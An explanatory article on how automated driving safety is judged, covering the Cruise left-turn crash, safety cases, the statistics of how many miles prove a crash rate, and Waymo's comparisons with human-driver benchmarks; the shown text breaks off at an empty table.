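# How the safety of automated driving is evaluated: crash outcomes, measures of capability and safety cases

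## Automated driving systems and three ways to judge their safety

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a vehicle, without human supervision, within stated conditions. The most familiar examples are robotaxis, which carry passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Developers, researchers and regulators disagree about whether such vehicles are safe enough, partly because they disagree about what evidence would show it. Some point to crash records, some to tests of the driving software, and some want a written argument that combines all the evidence.

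*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE, provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2 and below, a human has to watch the road constantly. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may need a human to take over. A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over within the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could.

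Robotaxis are Level 4, so they drive themselves only within certain conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). These are the roads, places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which engineers designed the system to drive. One ODD might cover the surface streets of a single city, day and night, in anything short of heavy fog. Like a human driver, an ADS has to notice when conditions have become too bad and pull over. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen think noticing is harder than pulling over. Their paper *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast.

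### From sensors to steering

A car at a green light makes an unprotected left turn when it crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules handle driving tasks in sequence. For this turn, perception uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect an approaching car and determine its distance and speed. Prediction forecasts where that car will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the turn, or chooses to wait. Control converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

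Engineers can test each module by itself and replace it when it fails, but problems arise where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that developers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with planning, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Hand-written rules are also incomplete, because nobody can write one for every unusual event on the street.

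The alternative is to train one neural network on the entire task, from sensor readings to a path or to steering and acceleration. Training then uses errors in the final driving output to correct the whole network, including the layers that process the images. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. First, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded traffic. Then developers use reinforcement learning, much of it in simulation, to reward wider safety margins and smoother driving, concentrating on rare and dangerous situations. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with such an end-to-end network in 2024. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the modular approach was much easier to debug but said that "codifying human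 values was really difficult".

The two designs overlap in practice. Guan and colleagues note that many current "end-to-end" systems keep structured intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space, and are called end-to-end because developers train all the parts towards the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which training runs through the entire model, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, and separate software checks each proposed path. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, made the same point in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), adding that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with companies that have chosen the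 purer design, and its argument concerns how easily engineers can inspect a system, not how often it crashes.

Ease of inspection does matter when judging safety, though. An investigator can compare an explicit prediction with what the other car did, but if the software doesn't output one, the investigator can judge only the driving itself.

### One left turn, three kinds of evidence

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi unit, began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming car was traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, and braked hard in the intersection to avoid a front-end collision. The other driver left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. *GM startup Cruise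 recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that the crash injured two people. The rest of this account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Cruise had an interest in how the crash was described.

Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, or about eight per million. This is an outcome measure, a count or rate of harm that has happened. It records what took place on real roads, which no test can do. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be several times higher or many times lower. Because Cruise counted only "such" incidents, the figure also leaves out crashes during left turns that followed a different pattern. The figure means little unless it is compared with the rate at which human drivers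 crash in the same turns.

A capability measure records how well the system performs its task, in a test or in use, whether or not harm follows. Engineers could rebuild the San Francisco scene in a simulator, vary the oncoming car's speed and path, and score each run on how far the predicted path was from the actual one and how small a gap the software accepted. Cruise also made a capability claim when it said that the software it released on July 6 would have chosen a different path and averted the collision. Engineers can collect thousands of such results before anyone gets hurt. But the results cover only the situations that engineers thought to include, and success on a re-run of one known crash is weak evidence that the system can handle other unusual behavior by drivers.

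A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the ADS makes unprotected left turns within its ODD without unreasonable risk. That claim depends on narrower ones: that the sensors detect oncoming vehicles early enough at any plausible speed; that the software forecasts their paths, including those of drivers who break the rules; and that the car can still get clear when a forecast is wrong. Simulator scores and crash counts are used as evidence for or against each of these claims.

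In safety-case terms, the 2022 crash weakened the claims that the software could forecast other cars' movements and get clear of them. The software relied on the other car's lane to predict its path, and stopped where a wrong prediction left the Cruise car exposed to a collision. Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across the fleet and reduced the ODD to a smaller area, in effect withdrawing those claims until it had better support for them. An obvious weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes the argument. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the developer even decides what "safe" means in its own case.

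### Lagging and leading indicators

Crashes are lagging indicators because they reveal a danger only after it has caused harm. Leading indicators record events that could lead to harm, such as near misses, speeding or running a red light. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a study for the UK Department for Transport, recommends that regulators collect both. Collisions are so rare that a small fleet produces too few to analyse, while near misses and violations accumulate quickly.

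However, nobody had established how closely the leading indicators track real crash risk, and Perren and colleagues hold that nobody can know this before deployment. For example, a car may brake hard often because it drives carelessly or because it drives carefully among careless people, and a count of hard braking doesn't distinguish the two. The same limitation applies to every capability measure, because a better score indicates greater safety only if better scores go with fewer or milder crashes.

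### Why nobody can write down correct driving in full

Testing an automated car requires a definition of correct behaviour, but engineers cannot define it for every situation on public streets. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, attribute much of this difficulty to the open world rather than to AI. In their example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. A rule against hitting pedestrians is easy to write, but if the specification doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain people, a car that keeps to its lane at an ordinary speed meets the specification and still hits the pedestrian. Hand-written software built to the same specification would have the same gap.

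Learned components make the gap harder to close. An engineer who spots the omission in hand-written software can add a rule about hidden areas, but in a trained network the requirement has to be met through the training data. The worked example in Nolte and colleagues ends by requiring that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. Engineers then have to test whether the network slows down beside parked cars, because they cannot work out its behaviour from its parameters, and a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal.

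Gaps in data are also harder to see than gaps in rules. Koopman and Widen imagine a training set with too few people in yellow clothing. A network trained on it might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or as a person at all, and inspecting the code would not reveal the fault. A network that learns from human drivers also learns their bad habits along with their skill. Rewards for safer driving can correct some of this, but the designers of the reward must still define good driving.

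Even a precise score may be a poor measure of safety. For example, a simple count of missed pedestrians gives the same weight to someone walking away on the far pavement as to someone at the kerb about to cross. Nolte and colleagues join earlier calls for research that connects AI models' performance scores to the safety of the whole vehicle.

### What counts as safe enough

Suppose the evidence were perfect. People would still have to decide what it should show, and four answers dominate the debate.

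The average human driver is the simplest benchmark, because crash statistics exist for it. But the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Perren and colleagues cite British figures for 2020 in which impairment and distraction contributed to 17% of collisions. If the drivers in those collisions covered few of the total miles, the remaining drivers would crash roughly 17% less often than the average. An ADS that crashed 10% less often than the average would meet this benchmark and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Nees that most respondents rate their own driving as above average, so an ADS that only beats the average might persuade few people.

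A competent and careful driver is the stricter comparison, and lawmakers have begun to use it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a draft UN regulation of January 2026 uses the phrase, and the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) describes the British standard as higher than that of the average driver. This comparison is hard to measure because police do not keep separate crash records for careful drivers. Assessors have to define such a driver with a mathematical model or a list of behaviours, so the comparison depends on their choices.

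Positive risk balance means a net reduction in harm. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the idea to the 2017 recommendations of a German ethics commission. In practice, it is often reduced to the average-driver test. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), an industry white paper, measures the balance against average human driving, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people typically state it as a lower death rate than in comparable human-driven vehicles. A literal net reduction is a stricter standard because it also depends on which trips automated vehicles replace. Koopman and Widen point out that mass transit is far safer than human-driven cars, so a robotaxi service could be safer per mile than the average driver and still increase total deaths if it drew its passengers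 from buses and trains.

Most safety standards use a broader goal, the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context under society's moral standards. This definition sets no numerical limit. *Risk Management Core* (2023) treats criteria such as positive risk balance as ways of defining where unreasonable risk begins, which places them within the broader goal. Koopman and Widen object to letting any single criterion define that threshold. In one of their hypothetical cases, human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Automated cars replace them and kill 50 a year, 10 in vehicles and 40 on foot. The system achieves a positive risk balance because total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have doubled, and many people, especially pedestrians, would call the new risk unreasonable.

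Lawbreaking raises the same conflict. One human-supervised driving feature rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and its maker had to recall it. Koopman and Widen ask what would follow if a study showed that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and improve safety overall. They answer that people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a machine programmed to break traffic law, and that a careful and competent driver would not do it either. A comparison of crash rates can also miss harm that doesn't involve a crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, many without a collision.

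Car makers usually analyse hazards one at a time and reduce the risk from each until it seems acceptable. The main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. A system could therefore pass this analysis on every hazard and still do more harm in total than the drivers it replaces.

Cruise's left-turn crash also gets different verdicts under different standards. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, once proposed a standard based on a human driver who does not cause a fault incident. The car did well by that standard, since the police report named the speeding driver as the party most at fault. Cruise still recalled the software on all 80 vehicles, in a filing that it made after discussions with NHTSA and called voluntary. NHTSA looks for specific defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen note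 that it has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall when making its decisions.

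## How many miles a crash record needs before it proves anything

A crash record like Cruise's for left turns is consistent with a range of true crash rates, and the width of that range depends on how many crashes the fleet has had and how far it has driven. Calculating the range shows that Waymo has driven far enough to settle the question of serious injuries, but not yet that of deaths.

### From a clean record to an upper limit

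If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − λ, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ. When λ is tiny, this is almost exactly e⁻ᵐ, where m = λn is the expected number of crashes in those n miles. A fleet will therefore have no crashes 37% of the time when one is expected, and 5% of the time when three are expected.

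A fleet whose true crash rate is above 3/n per mile has less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash. When a fleet does drive n miles without a crash, statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on its rate, although this does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

When a record includes crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate can be found from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k crashes as e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, where m is the expected number. The chance of one crash or none is then e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.7, so the upper limit after one crash in n miles or turns is 4.7/n. After two crashes it is about 6.3/n, and after three about 7.8/n. For Cruise's one crash in 123,560 left turns, the upper limit is 38 per million, nearly five times the reported rate. The lower limit, at which the chance of at least one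 crash is 5%, is 0.4 per million.

This reasoning became central to the debate in 2016, when *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied it to road deaths. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

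Estimating the death rate precisely takes many more miles. The random error in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the fleet were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so using them instead reduces the 11 billion miles to 161 million.

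*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that calculations like these rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from a different formula, and it makes little difference where dozens of deaths would occur, but it matters for a fleet much safer than human drivers. For a 90% improvement, the formula behind the 11 billion gives 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a record with no deaths requires 275 million. With the Poisson limits, a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would need about 580 million miles, far fewer than 11 billion, to have an 87% chance of showing that it was safer at all.

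The assumption of a 100-car fleet is now badly out of date. Such a fleet would cover 22 million miles a year, and Waymo drove more than twice that in the spring of 2026 alone. On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the resulting estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover that distance in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of the same exchange, Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a vehicle safe before anyone allows it on the roads in large numbers, whereas a fleet of 100,000 cars would already have that permission.

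### What 271 million miles show about serious injuries

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94.8%. Those figures imply about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The upper limit for three crashes is 7.8, which is still 87% below the number expected for human drivers.

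Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. A critic would have to show that the human benchmark is more than seven times too high, and more miles would not resolve that dispute because it is about how Waymo built the comparison.

The results for single cities are less secure. The counts below follow from the rates and mileages that Waymo publishes.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
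|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten such crashes. It is weaker evidence in Atlanta, where they would have had about two, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have none about 15% of the time.

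### What they show about deaths

The national death rate was 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A fleet with that death rate would average 2.8 deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven, and would have about a 6% chance of having none. Even a record without a death would therefore have just missed the 95% standard. Half-year rates can understate the full-year rate, but using the full-year rate for 2025 hardly changes the result. That rate was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), and it would require 272 million miles without a death, about a million more than Waymo had driven.

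*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument in January 2026, describes two fatal crashes that involved a Waymo. In one, in San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider.

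Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has too few miles to judge them. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, though, and contained three crashes through June 2026. The number of fatal crashes was therefore two or three, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report or a fatal crash fell outside the comparison, which covers surface streets.

This count shouldn't be compared with the national death rate, which measures deaths per mile rather than involvements in fatal crashes per mile. The Argument gives the example of two cars that each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. That is one death per 200,000 miles, but one involvement in a fatal crash per 100,000 miles. The article accuses David Zipper, who had argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer, of using deaths per mile for human drivers and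 involvements per mile for Waymo, which makes Waymo look about twice as deadly as it should.

The Argument calculates that human drivers, measured consistently, are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, they would be expected to have 4.8 such crashes, and Waymo has had two or three. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 14% of the time, and three or fewer about 29% of the time. The record is some evidence that Waymo is safer, but it is also compatible with a rate 30% above the human one if the count is two, or 60% above if it is three. The 56 million figure is rough. The article used a national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, and at the 2026 rate the expected number of crashes would be nearer four, which makes Waymo's record less impressive.

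Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. The Argument quotes his tally for Waymo as 0.14 for the seven-car wreck and 0.33 for the motorcyclist, or 0.47 deaths in all. If nobody else had died by June 2026, the rate would be 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles, about a sixth of the national rate. This is a fair way to share out harm, but one more fatal collision, with a single other car, would double the estimate.

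It can also be hard to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas in which, according to police, another car hit the man first. In a strict count of involvements, that crash counts the same as one that a Waymo caused.

### Koopman's twenty years

Around mid-2024, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver. He called the company's claim that it was already saving lives "hype". He started from 300 million miles, the distance needed to demonstrate a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. At 5 miles per ride, that came to 13 million miles a year, so reaching 300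 million would take 23 years. It would take 19 years at 6 miles per ride and 16.5 years at 7.

The estimate was right for the fleet of the time, and growth has since overtaken it. Waymo's total stood at 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026, so it drove 50.7 million in the next three months. At that pace, 300 million miles take about 18 months. (Waymo's total includes miles without passengers, which Koopman left out, so the growth in paid driving is somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests.)

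Waymo no longer meets the condition of no deaths, at least if every fatal crash involving its cars counts, so it needs more miles to pass the test. To show a rate below one fatal crash per 56 million miles, it needs about 350 million miles with two fatal crashes, or about 430 million with three. It could reach either total within about a year of June 2026 if its cars are involved in no more fatal crashes.

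### When the software changes

Koopman cautioned that his 20-year figure assumes software updates never introduce a new defect, and that caution has held up better than the figure. Waymo's 271 million miles come from a succession of releases, and the Poisson limit applies only if they all share one crash rate. Jang (2026) makes the same point about insurance for driverless cars in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The population of human drivers changes slowly, but each software release abruptly changes the risk that the insurer covers.

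Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers to estimate the technology's overall effect. Waymo adds that most of its driving is recent, and it did drive more than half of the 271 million miles after September 2025. But the precedent only supports using an average over past releases to estimate how the fleet has affected road safety so far, whereas a passenger cares about the safety of the release driving their car.

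How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives far enough in three months that human drivers would have about 11 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. A release used for those three months with four or fewer such crashes would pass the test without counting miles driven by earlier releases. At the national death rate, only about half a death would be expected over that distance. Even if no one died, testing a release on deaths would require engineers to leave the software unchanged for about a year and a half, which no developer is going to do.

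Jang offers a compromise between pooling all the data and starting a new record with each software release. His model estimates a crash rate from a general baseline, with adjustments for the city, the software version and the combination of the two, since software trained mostly in Phoenix might do worse in San Francisco. The fewer crashes a city or version has, the more its estimate relies on the average of the others instead of its own record.

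In a simplified form of the model, a city's own record gets a weight of Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1), where N is its number of crashes and τ measures how much cities differ. If τ is 0.5, four crashes give the city's record half the weight. Jang tried the full model on 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, and it predicted much better than a model that treated each city separately. The full model assumes that the next release will differ from the last about as much as earlier releases differed from one another, and a serious new defect would break that assumption.

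Strigini compares the problem to certifying airliners. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but regulators must decide whether a new type will too, or whether it is one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design. Waymo likewise does not approve new software on its crash record alone, but also relies on a separate safety framework and safety case.

### Combining road miles with earlier evidence

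The Poisson limit leaves out what engineers learn from design analysis, simulation and track tests before a car goes on the road. Bayesian inference includes this evidence by starting with a probability for each possible crash rate and updating those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But assessors can rarely justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and a choice that looks harmless can largely determine the result.

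Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied to road testing, requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 50% sure that the design goal is met". Of all the sets of starting probabilities that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence once the test evidence is included.

Suppose the goal is a death rate of 0.102 per 100 million miles, a tenth of the human rate of 1.02, and the assessors want to be 95% sure that the system is no worse than human drivers. The worst case puts half the probability at exactly 0.102 and half just above 1.02, because those rates make a record without deaths as unlikely as possible for a system that meets the goal and as likely as possible for one that is worse than human drivers. After n hundred million miles without a death, the odds that the system meets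 the goal have grown by a factor of e^(0.918n), where 0.918 is the difference between the two rates. The odds start at 1 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 320 million miles.

Assessors who began 90% sure would need only 81 million miles, and those who began 10% sure would need 560 million. The calculation would no longer work after a death, because the worst case would then put the favourable half of the probability at a rate of exactly zero, which a single death rules out. To continue, the assessors must also state the lowest rate they think is achievable.

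The method can reduce the miles needed, but only if good evidence supports the initial 90% confidence. Strigini stresses that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. He and Bev Littlewood made a related argument about commercial aircraft in 1993. They argued that flying before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence in a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per hour, and they did not think the other evidence could justify such a claim either.

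### From injuries to deaths

When there are too few deaths to compare directly, the quickest alternative is to infer death rates from injuries. The Argument defends this as standard practice, since researchers study a related but more common outcome when the one of interest is very rare. If Waymos hit fewer pedestrians, have fewer crashes that deploy airbags and seriously injure fewer people than human drivers do, they probably kill fewer people too. This inference is reasonable, though uncertain, and policymakers often act on weaker evidence.

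But the reduction in deaths may differ in size from the reduction in serious crashes. The two would match only if fatal crashes made up the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. The human share is about one in twelve, based on The Argument's 4.8 expected fatal involvements and the 58 expected serious crashes. Waymo's two known fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones, by its own definition of the category. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, and the human share mixes a national figure with local ones. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that an ADS can avoid many collisions by driving carefully but can do little about a speeding car that comes from behind while it waits at a light. Waymo's figures fit this explanation, with injury crashes down 96% at intersections but only 48% in front-to-rear collisions.

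Deaths might also eventually fall by more than injuries. Speeding, drunk driving, distraction and not wearing a seat belt are leading factors in fatal crashes, and Waymo points out that its cars avoid the first three and require seat belts.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) raise the harder problem that crashes may not happen independently. Human drivers make mistakes one at a time, but every car in a driverless fleet runs the same software, so a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. An overloaded mobile network or a power cut that disables a city's traffic signals could also affect hundreds of cars at once. Years of ordinary driving reveal little about such events. If one bad release caused five fatal crashes in a night, Waymo's count would rise from two or three to seven or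 eight, well above the four or five expected from human drivers over the same 271 million miles.

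## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which it estimates human drivers would have had 58. The 3 come from crash reports, and the estimate is based on police records and traffic counts. Waymo estimates how many milder crashes human drivers would have had in much the same way. Several choices in the method can raise or lower the result.

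### Counting the driverless crashes

Waymo's crash counts come from the Standing General Order (SGO), under which NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving. A company must file a report if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, and at first it asked for reports of nearly every crash, including contact that did little or no damage. One report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

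Records of human drivers' crashes include few this minor. Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes and more than half of property-damage crashes go unreported. Comparing every SGO report with police records would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 brought the SGO's damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, but it didn't address underreporting by human drivers.

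Waymo limits the comparison to four outcomes that both sets of records should capture: any reported injury, an airbag deploying in any vehicle, an airbag deploying in the Waymo, and a serious injury or death. An allegation of injury in the SGO report is enough for a crash to count under the first outcome. To identify serious injuries and deaths, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether an officer recorded anyone as killed or incapacitated. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians.

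Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was parked in a proper space or nothing touched it, because police data don't count such vehicles either. The comparison therefore omits some crashes that a Waymo may have contributed to. For example, if a Waymo brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash is left out, even though the company may have to report it under the SGO.

Turning the counts into rates requires mileage, which companies don't have to report under the SGO. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) classes incident reports without mileage as surveillance of safety events, and treats studies that adjust for distance driven as stronger evidence for comparisons. Waymo voluntarily publishes its rider-only miles, broken down into small map cells.

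### Building the human benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the peer-reviewed version of the method and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's employees took police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage from state databases, kept only the vehicle types, road types and places that matched Waymo's driving, and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo applies the same approach to newer data on its safety website.

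US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Vehicles in the US travelled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. As with deaths, a robotaxi fleet's rate should be compared with the second figure, which counts vehicles involved.

Waymo also corrects the human crash rate for crashes that people never report, but only for the any-injury outcome. If 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, the recorded ones are 68% of the total, and dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag benchmark, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, and it doesn't correct the serious-injury benchmark either. If some of those human crashes are also missing, Waymo's advantage in both categories is larger than it appears.

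The last step adjusts the human benchmark for where the cars drive. Suppose people do 20% of their driving in a dense city center, where they have 6 crashes per million miles, and 80% elsewhere, where they have 2. Their citywide average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving in the center, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 4.4. A fleet with a rate of 3.5 would then be safer than those drivers, even though its rate is above the citywide human average. In general, the adjusted benchmark is Σwᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of the fleet's miles in map cell i and rᵢ is the human crash rate there.

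Chen and colleagues developed this reweighting in 2024 and applied it to San Francisco. Their results appear in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees. In early testing, the fleet drove in areas with crash rates below the county average. After the commercial launch, riders took the cars into denser districts, and the benchmark rose to more than 30% above the county rate.

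The reweighting depends on estimates of how much people drive in each cell, so errors in those estimates make the benchmark wrong. If people drive twice as far downtown as the estimate assumes, their true crash rate there is half the calculated one. The method also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage comes as annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison understates their relative safety.

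Waymo's latest figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and neither adjustment creates this gap by itself. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. It would be about 66% without the reweighting as well, under the harsh assumption that reweighting had inflated the benchmark by 30% in every city.

### What the RAVE checklist demands

In January 2024 researchers from universities, insurers and the industry met in Washington to agree on how to compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. The meeting led to the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which makes fifteen recommendations (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). Staff of Waymo, Cruise and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, helped write it.

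Its first requirement is that the crash and mileage data for the ADS and for human drivers match in what counts as a crash and in driving conditions. Researchers should remove bias where they can. Where they can't, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the ADS look less safe. They should prefer outcomes they can measure directly, transform data only to get around a limitation or answer a new question, and report the statistical uncertainty.

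Five of the recommendations concern transparency. Researchers should cite their data sources, summarize both datasets, describe the fleet they evaluate, state the study's limitations and document each step so that others with the same data can repeat the work. The rest concern interpretation. Researchers should build on earlier work, ask a specific question and draw only conclusions that the study design can support. They should also be cautious about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones, because the two often have different causes.

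The checklist asks for crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. Suppose one ADS drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than the benchmark drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

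The RAVE checklist is not intended to prescribe data or methods, so a study can follow all fifteen recommendations and still compare robotaxis with a group of human drivers that a critic considers the wrong benchmark.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Over 271.3 million rider-only miles, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is 841 fewer injury crashes than expected at the benchmark rate. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle was also 82% lower, at 0.29 per million miles compared with 1.61. The rate of crashes in which the Waymo's own airbag deployed was 0.05 per million miles, 95% below the benchmark of 1.06.

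In the human benchmark, about two thirds of airbag crashes set off an airbag in the car being counted, compared with about a sixth for Waymo. Frontal impacts set off the front airbags, so Waymo's lower share would make sense if its worst collisions are mostly ones in which another car drives into a Waymo.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Any-airbag crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
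|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
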